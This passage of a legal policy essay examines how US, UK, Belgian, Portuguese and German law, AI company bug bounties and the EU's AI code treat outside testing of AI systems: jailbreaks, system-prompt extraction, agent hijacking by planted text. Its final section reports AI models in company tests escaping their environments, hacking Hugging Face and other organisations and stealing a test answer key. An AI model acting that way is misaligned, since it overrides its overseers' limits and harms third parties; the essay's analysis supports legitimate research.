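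HackerOne applies its older safe harbor, for ordinary software, to new programmes by default, but companies have to opt in to the one for AI. HackerOne (2026) announced the AI safe harbor without naming any company that had adopted it. The announcement listed Anthropic as a customer, but that isn't evidence of adoption. In the May 2026 record of Anthropic's bug bounty on the platform, the fields for both safe harbors are empty, although the disclosure programme that the bounty replaced had adopted the older one, according to Anthropic (2026). An empty field doesn't prove that a company refused, but a researcher shouldn't assume that Anthropic has adopted the AI safe harbor.

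### What Anthropic and OpenAI offer

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay outsiders to find flaws, but their public programmes exclude most jailbreaks. Anthropic's bug bounty covers flaws in its infrastructure and code. People who find jailbreaks can email them to a separate address. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* describes a second programme that some of them can join. It pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across many requests, if it gets detailed and harmful biological information past the company's classifiers.

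OpenAI (2026) launched a safety bounty in March for problems that pose a risk of abuse but don't count as security flaws. It accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time, and of flaws that expose OpenAI's proprietary information. The programme excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks.

| Programme | Jailbreaks | Publishing the findings |
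|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | Excluded | After Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks, by accepted applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent, even once it has fixed the flaw |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | Excluded, apart from private campaigns | OpenAI's 2024 bounty rules required its authorisation, with a target of 90 days |

A company may have sensible reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. Some only make a model use rude language, to take OpenAI's example, and paying for each of those would be expensive and pointless. But excluding jailbreaks from a bug bounty can also exclude them from the legal promise attached to it. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over research that follows its bug bounty policy, and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. A researcher who emails a jailbreak to Anthropic could argue that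 the company had invited the report, which would make a lawsuit look unreasonable. However, an invitation to report a jailbreak is not clearly permission to look for one.

Anthropic's bug bounty policy still has the clause on "final and sole discretion", though the company says it will generally presume good faith if researchers follow the rules. One of those rules is to comply with all applicable laws at all times, which makes the promise partly circular. The researchers who most need protection aren't sure whether their testing violates the CFAA, and if it does, they have broken the policy too. Anthropic also promises only that it won't take legal action. Declaring the research authorised, as HackerOne's text does, would protect researchers better.

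Neither Anthropic's legal promise nor OpenAI's announcement of its safety bounty guarantees that a tester can keep an account. Anthropic's model safety programme comes closest to a technical safe harbor. It gives accepted participants free access to a version of its latest model for authorised red teaming. In exchange, they sign a non-disclosure agreement that extends to details of the classifiers and models they test. This may be unacceptable to academics who need to publish, though freelancers may be content with it.

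Both companies also choose many of their testers. Johnson reports that OpenAI vets applicants for its red-teaming network and commissions their work, with some members contributing as little as five to ten hours a year. Invited testers face much less legal risk than uninvited ones. But a company that selects testers and decides what they may publish keeps much of the control that independent research is supposed to avoid.

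### People whom a company's promise can't bind

A company can give up its own claims but not anyone else's. HackerOne says this explicitly in its statement, and GitHub, the code-hosting company, similarly warns researchers about its own safe harbor. Many AI products involve several companies. For example, if a shop builds its customer-service bot on OpenAI's model, permission from OpenAI to test the model doesn't cover the shop's customer database.

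A cloud provider that hosts the product may have its own rules. Anthropic's earlier disclosure policy excluded systems that a service provider owned or controlled, even if they appeared under an Anthropic web address. OpenAI requires people who test its agents' connections to outside tools to respect the terms of the companies that run those tools.

An AI company's promise not to sue does not waive other people's claims. If a test exposes a user's medical questions, the user can still bring whatever privacy claim the law allows, even if the company forgives the intrusion into its computers. A publisher whose articles appear in the system's output during a test also keeps whatever claims it has. The company cannot prevent a prosecutor from acting either, but its statement that it had authorised the test would be useful evidence for the defence.

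### How the promises apply to the five cases

In Case 1, where a researcher gets a chatbot to produce forbidden content, the government's policy gives better protection than the companies' promises. A federal prosecutor would struggle to identify a file or account that was off limits to the researcher, and would then have to explain why the test wasn't good-faith research. But the public programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI exclude ordinary jailbreaks. The researcher would be better off testing a product whose maker has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and listed the chatbot as in scope.

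The prosecutor's argument is slightly stronger in Case 2, because the company may keep the system prompt in a file closed to customers. The model's training to keep the prompt secret could also help show that the researcher knew it was off limits. Under the policy, prosecutors should still decline the case if the researcher only wanted to report the leak. OpenAI's safety bounty may cover the leak as exposed proprietary information. HackerOne's framework should cover it too, unless the researcher then uses the prompt in a competing product.

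Case 3 depends on whether the personal data comes from training or from another user's account. The Justice Department specifically mentions entering someone else's account as conduct that prosecutors may charge. A researcher who enters one by accident should stop at once. A 2024 copy of OpenAI's bounty rules required testers to report such data immediately and delete it, and Anthropic's policy excuses access to other people's data only if it was inadvertent. Repeating the prompt to collect more examples would therefore put at risk both the government's promise not to prosecute and the company's promise not to sue. If the model recites personal data from its training, the researcher hasn't entered anyone's account, but Anthropic might treat the leak as a problem with the model's answers, which its bug bounty doesn't cover.

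OpenAI explicitly wants reports on the technique in Case 4, planting text that takes over an agent. But under the 2024 rules, testers could use only their own accounts unless OpenAI authorised otherwise. A researcher can test the technique within those rules by creating a second test account to act as the victim. If the researcher uses a stranger's agent instead, OpenAI can't consent on the stranger's behalf, and the researcher will find it much harder to persuade a prosecutor that the test was designed to avoid harm.

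In Case 5, where a banned researcher returns under a false name, the wording of the ban matters again. The Justice Department won't argue that a breach of terms automatically ended someone's permission, and it doesn't treat using a pseudonym as a crime in itself. But once a person has received and understood an unambiguous written order to stay away, prosecutors will consider any later access unauthorised. An automated notice that an account has broken the rules may not be clear enough. Even after a clear order, the researcher could ask the prosecutor to decline the case as good-faith research, though the false name would make the claim of good faith harder to believe.

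The companies' promises don't help this researcher much. Anthropic requires bounty hunters to sign up with a HackerOne email address and label their traffic with their HackerOne username, so someone hiding from the company can't follow its rules. OpenAI accepts reports of flaws that let people evade bans, but it has not given banned users permission to come back. The appeal that Longpre and colleagues proposed would help the researcher more, because a successful one would restore the original account, and the researcher would no longer need a false name.

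## Laws outside the United States that protect researchers

An American researcher depends largely on prosecutors and companies, who can change their minds. Belgium and Portugal have written an exemption for security research into law. A researcher who meets the conditions can rely on the exemption in court, even if a prosecutor wants to bring the case. Germany has drafted an exemption but not enacted it, and the United Kingdom has promised one but not published the text.

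### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

A person commits the basic offence in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* by making a computer do something in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The British offence is complete even if the attempt to gain access fails, whereas the main CFAA offence requires obtaining information.

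Access includes using a program and having data displayed, so every conversation with a chatbot counts as access. Access is unauthorised if nobody entitled to control it has consented to access "of the kind in question". The definition doesn't mention passwords, closed folders or any other barrier.

In Case 1, where a paying customer gets a chatbot to produce forbidden content, a prosecutor could argue that the company consented to ordinary questions but not to jailbreaks. The researcher would answer that the "kinds" of access are the ones the act lists, such as altering, copying and using, and that the company allows every customer to use its model.

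Two older cases offer some guidance. In *Bignell*, two police officers asked an operator for information from the police national computer for private purposes, and the court found no unauthorised access. In *Allison*, an employee who was allowed to open certain customer accounts opened others, and the House of Lords held that this was an offence. The difference between the cases resembles the American distinction between misusing a file one may open and opening a file that is off limits. On that view, the researcher in Case 1 has the better argument.

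But a contract matters more in Britain. According to *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for England and Wales, an employee is guilty only if the employer clearly defined the limits of their access. Under the guidance, prosecutors should look for those limits in the employment contract, and even in office practices and spoken advice. The US Justice Department has mostly told its lawyers not to rely on contracts in this way. If British courts treated a chatbot's terms like an employment contract, a clear ban on bypassing safeguards could make Case 1 riskier in England than in the United States.

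The prosecutor also has to prove that the person knew the access was unauthorised, and recklessness isn't enough. As under the CFAA, this protects a researcher in Case 3 who comes across another user's conversation by accident, but not one who goes back to look for more. The requirement helps careful researchers less when their access depends on the terms, because they have probably read those terms.

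The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for research. The Crown Prosecution Service lists factors for prosecutors to consider when deciding whether a case is in the public interest, and good-faith testing isn't among them. The list does include reputational damage to the victim, which an accurate report of a serious flaw may well cause. The guidance also mentions Glen Mangham, who broke into Facebook's computers and was sentenced to eight months in custody, which the Court of Appeal later halved. His lawyers had described him as an ethical hacker, but most research exemptions would not have covered him, because he had altered programs on Facebook's systems and the company discovered the intrusion itself.

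A separate offence covers unauthorised acts that intentionally or recklessly impair the reliability of data, and it carries a maximum sentence of ten years. The CPS cites a ruling that a computer's data becomes unreliable if it records information as coming from the wrong person. In Case 5, where a banned researcher returns under a false name, a prosecutor could apply that reasoning to the sign-up form. That would be a harsh use of the offence, but under the guidance, masquerading as someone else is also a reason to prosecute.

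British law excuses one kind of privacy test. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it an offence to re-identify people in de-identified data without permission. Its section on testing, *Re-identification* (2018), excuses someone who was checking how well the de-identification worked, did not intend to cause damage or distress, and reasonably believed the test was in the public interest. The tester must also notify the regulator or the organisation that de-identified the data, within 72 hours where feasible.

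This could help in Case 3 if a model trained on anonymised hospital records revealed enough to identify a patient. It would not apply if the model output a phone number that nobody had de-identified. It also does not excuse an offence under the Computer Misuse Act, so a test it excuses could still be criminal under that Act.

### The defence the British government has promised

In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who "meet certain safeguards", a pledge quoted in the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister*. The campaign, which represents people in the industry, called it a breakthrough. The government announced in May 2026 that it would amend the act, but sources briefed on the plans told The Record, for *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, that the defence would be very narrow:

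- It would apply only to scanning systems that face the internet.
- Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming that it was real.
- They would have to do the work personally.
- Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. About 300 people held that accreditation.

A defence on these terms would be almost useless in Case 1, because a jailbreak requires a conversation with the model, which goes beyond scanning a system from outside for known weaknesses. Having to stop at the first success would also be a problem. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so one forbidden answer doesn't show whether the filter fails once in a thousand attempts or every time. The defence would be no better in Case 3, where a researcher has to see some output to know that the model leaks personal data.

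On December 9, 2026, the UK government launched its National Cyber Action Plan. The Cabinet Office (2026) said in *Security Minister issues Call to Action* that the planned legal defence would let "cyber security companies" test organisations' security without fear of prosecution. That sounds broader than scanning, but it mentions only companies. Martin reports in *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* that the plan doesn't specify who would qualify or what safeguards would apply. British researchers have no more protection for now, because the government intends to legislate through a National Security Bill that was still unpublished on the day of the launch, according to KBY Technologies' *National Cyber Action Plan* (2026).

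### Belgium, Portugal and Germany

European Union law is somewhat more favourable to researchers. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalise unauthorised access only where someone gets past a security measure. Its preamble adds that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution. The preamble to NIS 2, the EU's 2022 directive on cybersecurity, encourages but does not require governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting researchers and to exempt them from civil liability.

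Belgium introduced an exemption for security researchers in February 2023 and kept it in its 2024 law implementing NIS 2. Portugal created a similar exemption through Decree-Law 125/2025, which took effect on April 3, 2026, according to CIBERIA's *New Cybersecurity Law in Portugal*. Germany's justice ministry published a draft exemption in 2024, but the government collapsed before parliament could pass it.

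| | Belgium | Portugal | Germany (2024 draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No intent to defraud or harm | Solely to find flaws and improve security by reporting them | To find a security gap and report it |
| Payment | No separate rule | Nothing beyond normal professional pay | No separate rule |
| Whom to tell | The organisation and the national cyber authority | The owner, the national cyber authority and anyone responsible for affected personal data | The operator, the manufacturer or the federal cyber authority |
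| Deadline | First notice within 24 hours, full report within 72 | Immediately | None stated |
| Limits on the test | Only what is necessary and proportionate | Only what is necessary, with no disruption or damage | Only what is necessary |
| Data | No separate rule | Obey data protection law, keep data confidential, delete it within 10 days of the fix | No separate rule |

None of the three requires the owner's permission. This is the main difference from most company programmes, which protect only tests the company has listed.

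The Belgian exemption covers offences such as hacking, computer sabotage and intercepting communications. Researchers need the national authority's agreement to publish a flaw. The authority can therefore block publication, perhaps indefinitely if the flaw has no complete fix, but a company can't do so on its own.

Portugal's exemption is narrower. It covers unauthorised access and interception, as ThaiCERT explains in *Portugal amends cybercrime law, allowing security researchers to legally test systems* (2025). It excludes methods including phishing, malware, denial-of-service attacks and social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving away access. A jailbreak that tells the model a false story resembles social engineering, but it deceives no person. A researcher should therefore be able to show that the exclusion does not apply, although the law does not explicitly address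 deceiving machines.

The rule on payment is manageable for academics and employees. Freelancers who hope for a bounty have more reason to worry, because a reward for a flaw that nobody hired them to find may not count as normal pay. In an interview, VdA's *Cybersecurity law* (2025), the Portuguese lawyer Inês Antas de Barros supports the aim of the reform but warns that applying it may carry risks.

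Current German law makes it an offence to access specially protected data that is not intended for the person accessing it. The protection need not be strong. In January 2024, a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a company's database with a password that anyone could read in the company's software. The database exposed the details of about 700,000 shoppers. An appeal court upheld the conviction later that year.

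Under the draft, access would not be unauthorised if the person intended to find and report a security gap and the access was necessary for that. This would probably have helped the Jülich programmer, who had been investigating a fault for a client. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research, but in August 2026 Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) were still calling for changes to the law in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, written for Germany's informatics society, the Gesellschaft für Informatik. The society's announcement, *Zeit zu handeln*, also asks for better treatment of volunteers who look for flaws. British industry bodies told The Record that Germany already has a less restrictive law than Britain. That may be true of the offence, but German researchers still have no exemption.

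### Contract claims after a lawful test

The Portuguese exemption and the German draft concern criminal offences, so a company could still sue a researcher for breaking its terms and close their account. The Belgian law gives some further protection for sharing the information needed in a report, but doesn't appear to stop a company from enforcing its terms. Petersen and colleagues treat trade secret and copyright law as separate problems for researchers, which a change to the criminal code alone would not solve.

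Under a 2009 EU copyright directive, someone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it works to understand the ideas behind it, as long as they do so while using it in permitted ways. Contract terms that forbid this are void. A researcher who downloads a model with its software can rely on this rule, but a chatbot customer probably can't, because they never have a copy.

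### Whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability

Legislators wrote these exemptions for flaws such as an unsecured database, but the wording may be broad enough to cover an AI model that can be prompted to violate its instructions. NIS 2 defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in a technology product or service that a cyber threat can exploit. EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could damage or adversely affect computer systems, their users or "other persons".

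The words "other persons" help the researcher in Case 1, because they cover people who are neither the company nor its customers but are at risk if a chatbot gives out instructions for a weapon. The EU's AI Act supports this reading, because it treats inputs designed to make a model err as a way of exploiting "AI specific vulnerabilities". That provision applies only to high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, and doesn't define "vulnerability" for other laws. Even so, a Belgian or Portuguese court would have good grounds for accepting that a failed weapons filter is a vulnerability, though the argument would be much weaker for a chatbot that tells a rude joke.

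The German draft covers a weakness "or other security risk", which might be even broader. But the researcher in Case 1 may not need an exemption in Germany, because the offence covers only data that is stored or being transmitted. The researcher could again argue that the model generated the answer on the spot.

The procedures fit Case 1 less well than the definitions do. Suppose a researcher in Brussels wants to measure how often a filter fails. The first forbidden answer starts the 24-hour reporting period, and each further attempt has to be necessary to verify the flaw. Twenty repetitions are easy to justify, but twenty thousand, to compare several models, may not be. The Belgian and Portuguese laws protect people who find and report a flaw, but much AI research measures flaws that are already known.

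Case 3 fits the definition easily, since a model that reveals another user's data has a conventional confidentiality flaw. The limits on data are harder to meet. In Portugal, the researcher must obey data protection law, which normally requires a legal basis for handling personal data, and must tell whoever is responsible for that data. If the model memorised a phone number from the web, the responsible party is presumably the AI company, but it could also be the website where the number first appeared. Portugal also requires the researcher to delete the data within ten days of the fix. If the company never fully fixes the leak, the ten days never begin, though data protection law would still require the researcher to delete what they no longer need.

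### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to test them adversarially. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. Its chapter on safety and security contains a promise very close to the legal and technical safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues requested.

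Companies that sign it agree to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models after release. They also agree not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for their testing or for publishing the results. "Technical" retaliation would presumably include closing an account. In return, evaluators must not:

- intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
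- intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law
- intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten the company or anyone else
- ignore the company's published disclosure procedure

That procedure can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. This is much more generous to researchers than Anthropic's model safety bounty, whose participants need the company's consent to publish even after a fix.

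The code gives uninvited testers little protection, because the promise covers only evaluators to whom the company has given access. The company has to publish its selection criteria, but it decides who meets them. It also doesn't have to provide access if it shows that its model is at least as safe as one already assessed. A researcher in Case 1 who opens an account and writes jailbreaks would have trouble claiming to be an external evaluator.

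The code singles out four dangers: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. A chosen evaluator would be well protected in Case 1 if the forbidden content concerned weapons or cyberattacks. Leaks of personal data are not on the list, so a company may have no reason under the code to invite anyone to carry out Case 3. The rule on user data still helps an evaluator who comes across some by accident. They have to collect no more than necessary, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows.

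By August 2025, signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the promise to evaluators. Meta refused to sign.

Signing the code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign can show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory that sued an evaluator would give the Commission a reason to doubt its compliance. But the evaluator isn't a party to the code and probably couldn't use it to get the lawsuit dismissed. A written access agreement with the same promise not to sue would be much safer for the evaluator.

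### Researcher, company and server in different countries

Britain and the United States do not have to recognise Portugal's exemption for security researchers. Suppose a researcher in Lisbon meets all of Portugal's conditions while testing an American company's chatbot, and the server that answers is in London. The researcher commits no punishable access offence in Portugal, but British law can still apply because the Computer Misuse Act covers people abroad who access a computer in the UK without authorisation. The CFAA can also apply because it protects foreign computers that affect American commerce.

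Researchers may not know that they are using a computer in Britain, because cloud companies move work between data centres. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) suggests that a link to England and Wales could exist even if the activity only passed through a server there. It is hard to find support for this in the Computer Misuse Act, which lists the location of the accused and of the computer accessed as the relevant links for the basic offence.

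Britain can also prosecute its nationals for what they do abroad on the basis of their nationality, but only if the act was also an offence where they did it. A British researcher who works in Lisbon under the Portuguese exemption could argue that it was not. That argument would not help if the server were in Britain, because the server's location is enough by itself to give Britain jurisdiction. The defence described to The Record would make the law's treatment of researchers more uneven, since a foreign researcher living in London could commit the offence but could never use the defence.

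A foreign prosecutor also has to get custody of the researcher, and extradition treaties usually require the conduct to be a crime in both countries. A domestic exemption may therefore give indirect protection for as long as the researcher stays at home. *Allison* began when the US government sought to extradite an alleged accomplice of the employee, who worked for American Express in Florida, from England. The Lords had to decide whether opening the accounts would have been a crime under English law.

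Belgium's exemption was designed for systems located in Belgium, so a researcher in Brussels who tests a chatbot hosted in Ireland or Virginia can't safely assume that it applies. This may exclude most of the tests that Belgian researchers want to run on hosted AI products.

Companies can sue across borders more easily than prosecutors can bring charges. Terms of service typically name the courts that will hear disputes, and OpenEvidence sued Pathway in Massachusetts over prompts that a doctor had allegedly typed in Montreal. EU law generally lets consumers insist on being sued in their home country, even if the contract names courts elsewhere. But that rule covers only people acting outside their trade or profession, so it protects hobbyists but probably not professional security researchers.

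## The case for a statutory right to test AI systems, and the case against

Congress could follow Belgium and Portugal and protect security researchers by statute. The argument for an American statute that covers AI testing has four premises:

1. People outside AI companies find flaws that the companies miss or don't publish.
2. The risk of a lawsuit or a criminal charge deters some of them from looking.
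3. The promises that prosecutors and companies have made don't remove that risk.
4. A statute could remove it at an acceptable cost.

The evidence that legal risk deters research is good for ordinary software but limited for AI. The drawbacks of a statutory right to test AI systems are harder to judge because they depend on how Congress words the statute.

### What outsiders find

Gamero-Garrido, Savage and colleagues wrote in *Quantifying the Pressure of Legal Risks on Third-party Vulnerability Research* (2017) that outsiders who audit software on their own initiative find the vast majority of critical flaws. This did not surprise them, since such outsiders far outnumber the people any one company could employ. They gave the claim as background and did not measure it.

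AI companies also need outsiders because customers use general-purpose models in settings the makers never considered. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *FLARE-AI* that makers therefore can't identify every critical flaw on their own, and that some flaws affect many companies' models at once. An outsider who finds such a flaw can tell all of those companies, while a company's own testers have little reason to help its competitors.

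Klyman and colleagues complained in 2024 that AI companies cited their own red teaming as evidence of safety but released no evaluations that others could reproduce. Customers and regulators then have to take the companies' word for the results.

But outsiders also fail to report flaws for reasons unrelated to the law, which a right to test would not by itself fix. The FLARE-AI paper compares 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and draws on the views of 49 experts. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, or which one to use. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three of the 12 systems accepted anonymous reports. Longpre and others had already written in a 2025 paper on third-party flaw disclosure that AI flaw reporting was neither streamlined nor interoperable. FLARE-AI is meant to solve this with a single form that can go to several companies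 and databases.

### Whether legal risk deters research

Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, give the most detailed account of how legal risk affects researchers. They interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and Britain who had experienced such risk, and eight lawyers and other professionals who help them. The researchers discussed 130 projects and incidents from more than three decades. According to *Above the Parapets* (2026), a post on the blog of disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection, the interviews totaled 54 hours and ran from November 2024 to January 2026.

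Some of the researchers had abandoned projects or left a whole area of research. Others had "stockpiled" flaws, keeping them secret for fear of the consequences. Three said that people had offered them life-changing sums for their stockpiles and their silence. One admitted considering it but did not sell. Criminals can still discover a stockpiled flaw themselves, and they have a reason to steal the researcher's notes.

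*The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports that researchers named contract law as a source of risk far more often than any other. The CFAA came second and the DMCA third, followed by defamation, Britain's Computer Misuse Act and fraud. Campaigns for reform have concentrated on anti-hacking laws, so a successful campaign could leave the risk researchers named most often in place.

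A company or public body can also stop research even when its legal claim is weak. In *MBTA v. Anderson*, the 2008 case about free rides on the Boston subway, a judge issued a temporary order that kept the three MIT students from giving their conference talk. Another judge lifted the order ten days later, but the conference was already over. But a lawyer told Park and Thomas that vendors often drop a threat as soon as the researcher's lawyer appears, so free legal advice might achieve some of what supporters want from a statute, and much sooner.

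Interviews with people who have had legal trouble can't establish how common it is. To measure that, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues surveyed people who had posted to mailing lists about software flaws. Of the 110 who took part, 22% said they had received legal threats over their research, and two had been sued. Just over 38% agreed that legal concerns had kept them from studying a particular product. Respondents were more likely to agree strongly with this reason than with alternatives such as a lack of time or data. But the survey went to 1,369 people, and those with a grievance may have been more inclined to answer.

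Doe and Whittaker (2026), in *Under Pressure*, surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists who cover the field. About half had received a legal threat, and 63% of those had not retracted or changed anything as a result. This is limited evidence against the claim that threats deter research, because people who receive a threat have usually done the work already, and the figure leaves out projects that were never started. Of all respondents, 44% said that fear of threats had affected their work, though this includes fear of criminals as well as lawyers. Doe and Whittaker also warn that their sample was not random.

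### How much of the evidence concerns AI

Very little of this research is about people who test AI systems. The 2017 survey predates ChatGPT by five years. Most of the researchers in Doe and Whittaker's sample study malware and ordinary security flaws. Pisaniello and colleagues mention AI only as a tool that helps people find flaws faster.

The evidence specific to AI mostly concerns account bans, such as those described in the 2024 safe-harbor proposal. Supporters of the 2024 copyright exemption couldn't point to anyone who had given up a test because of Section 1201, and OpenEvidence sued only competitors.

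Academics often publish papers on jailbreaks, which a sceptic might cite as evidence that researchers aren't deterred. Klyman and colleagues reply that much of this research comes from laboratories with direct connections to the companies they assess, and that thousands of less well-connected researchers may be unwilling to take the risk. They don't explain how they arrived at "thousands", and researchers who decided against testing would be hard to count. Still, AI companies' terms forbid much of what researchers in the older studies were worried about doing, so it is reasonable to expect a similar effect. That expectation rests on an analogy, but a survey of AI testers could check it inexpensively.

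### Asking for permission

A cautious researcher could ask the company first. Gamero-Garrido and colleagues tested this by having two academics and two independent researchers, all well established, ask 75 makers of consumer technology for permission to examine a product. Two other researchers withdrew before the study began because they feared retribution from companies.

After exclusions, 15 of the 53 companies in the analysis gave permission. The academics got it from 13 of 33 companies and the independents from 2 of 20. Most of the other companies never replied. Four of the 15 that agreed wanted editorial control over the published report.

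Companies have become more welcoming since then, but the main AI bounty programmes still exclude most jailbreaks. Klyman and colleagues say several AI companies told them they would not change their policies until the government compelled them to. Leading AI companies promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but Klyman and colleagues judged almost a year later that few had kept the promise.

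The Justice Department's charging policy doesn't fill the gap, since nobody can enforce it in court. Some researchers in Park and Thomas's study doubted that recent improvements would last, because so many depended on informal decisions or non-binding guidance. The third premise is therefore the best supported of the four, although the remaining risk may be small.

### Objections to a statute

The security company Rapid7 has drafted a right to test in its *Proposed security researcher protection under CFAA*. Under this draft, researchers could defeat certain civil suits under the CFAA by proving that they had acted solely for good-faith security research. The draft sets conditions on how researchers test, what data they keep, whom they tell and when they publish.

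Opponents worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Rapid7 agrees that they will, which is why its conditions mostly concern conduct. The researcher must limit the damage and try to report any flaw to the computer's owner or to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, before telling anyone else. A thief who has already sold the data can't meet these conditions, but one caught early might still claim to have been about to report the flaw. A court would have to judge that claim from the notes, the timing and the amount of data taken, as courts routinely do with similar claims. The objection is stronger against a defence to criminal charges, because a guilty person facing prison has more reason to claim to be a researcher.

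Tests can also expose the data of people who never agreed to take part, as in Case 3, where a researcher gets a model to reveal personal information. Rapid7's draft would require researchers to take reasonable steps to obtain and keep only what they reasonably believe is directly necessary, and not to publish anyone's identifiable information without permission. These requirements would reduce the exposure but can't eliminate it, so people whose data is exposed should keep their right to sue. They would keep any claim under privacy law, because the draft affects only suits under the CFAA.

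The objection that published jailbreaks help attackers is harder to answer. Klyman and colleagues say that safety testing adds no risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. This claim is too strong. An intelligence service may well find a jailbreak without help, but a less skilled attacker may have to wait until somebody posts one.

A statute can protect testing without protecting every kind of publication. Rapid7's draft would make researchers wait a reasonable time before publishing, depending on how severe the flaw is, how hard it is to mitigate and whether the owner is willing to try. For a flaw with no complete fix, a researcher might reasonably publish how often a filter fails and keep the working prompts private. Jailbreaks would not realistically stay secret without such a statute either. Longpre and colleagues note in the FLARE-AI paper that people already post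 many of them on social media, sometimes irresponsibly, and they blame this partly on the difficulty of finding the right place to report.

Competitors may describe copying as research. If a rival of OpenEvidence extracted its system prompt, reported the leak the same day and then built the contents into its own product, it could claim to have improved security. Rapid7's draft deals with this fairly well, because the word "solely" rules out a second, commercial purpose and the limit on keeping information rules out storing the prompt for later use. The draft also preserves trade secret claims. But an honest researcher could lose the defence by publishing a system prompt that a court later decides was a trade secret, and nobody yet knows whether most system prompts are trade secrets.

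A final argument against a statutory right is that AI companies already hire testers, and some pay well. These testers are useful, but the companies choose them and often decide what they may publish. The software industry made a similar argument against a copyright exemption years ago, saying that almost all companies had careful processes for working with outsiders. But Gamero-Garrido and colleagues found that only a minority of companies would give permission to test when asked. In mid-2026, AI companies' own tests also went badly wrong.

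### When the makers' own tests got out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with some of their safeguards turned off. The test environment's only link to the outside was through another company's software. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) recount in *AI Gone Rogue* that on July 9 the models exploited a flaw in that software and reached the internet. Two days later, the models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,000 actions there. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* explains that the models stole the answer key to their test, and remarks that humans would go to prison for that.

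Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left some of its test environments connected.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. In August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) criticised OpenAI in a multistate letter for failing to confirm that its test environment was actually isolated. California says OpenAI later told the state's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Some agents had reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses.

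Two lawsuits followed in California courts. In September, the public-interest group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology accused OpenAI of unfair business practices and of violating the state's anti-hacking law (Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The state sued on November 16, alleging that OpenAI created a public nuisance and misled people about its testing. It seeks $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. OpenAI says the state has singled it out.

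Cohen and colleagues think the CFAA might apply too, through the offence of recklessly causing damage. But although recklessness is enough for the damage, the access itself must be intentional, and OpenAI can argue that nobody intended its models to enter Hugging Face. California's law may be easier to use because it also covers a person who knowingly "causes" access. A 2025 California statute also bars the defence that the AI acted on its own, so a researcher whose test agent unexpectedly accessed a stranger's files might be unable to blame the agent either.

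A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents on September 30. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy then introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham (2026), *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Separately, Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A liability law aimed at OpenAI could also cover an academic who runs an agent in an experiment, depending on how Congress defines an "operator".

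Both sides can cite these incidents. Opponents of a right to test can point out that well-funded professionals, working in environments they had built for the purpose, still broke into other people's computers. Supporters can reply that the outsiders at Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and that typing prompts into a chatbot is far less dangerous than giving hacking tasks to hundreds of agents. The second point is true of Case 1, where a researcher gets a chatbot to give forbidden content, but less true of Case 4, where a researcher takes over an agent that can act on its own. A statute should therefore require anyone testing an agent to confine it.

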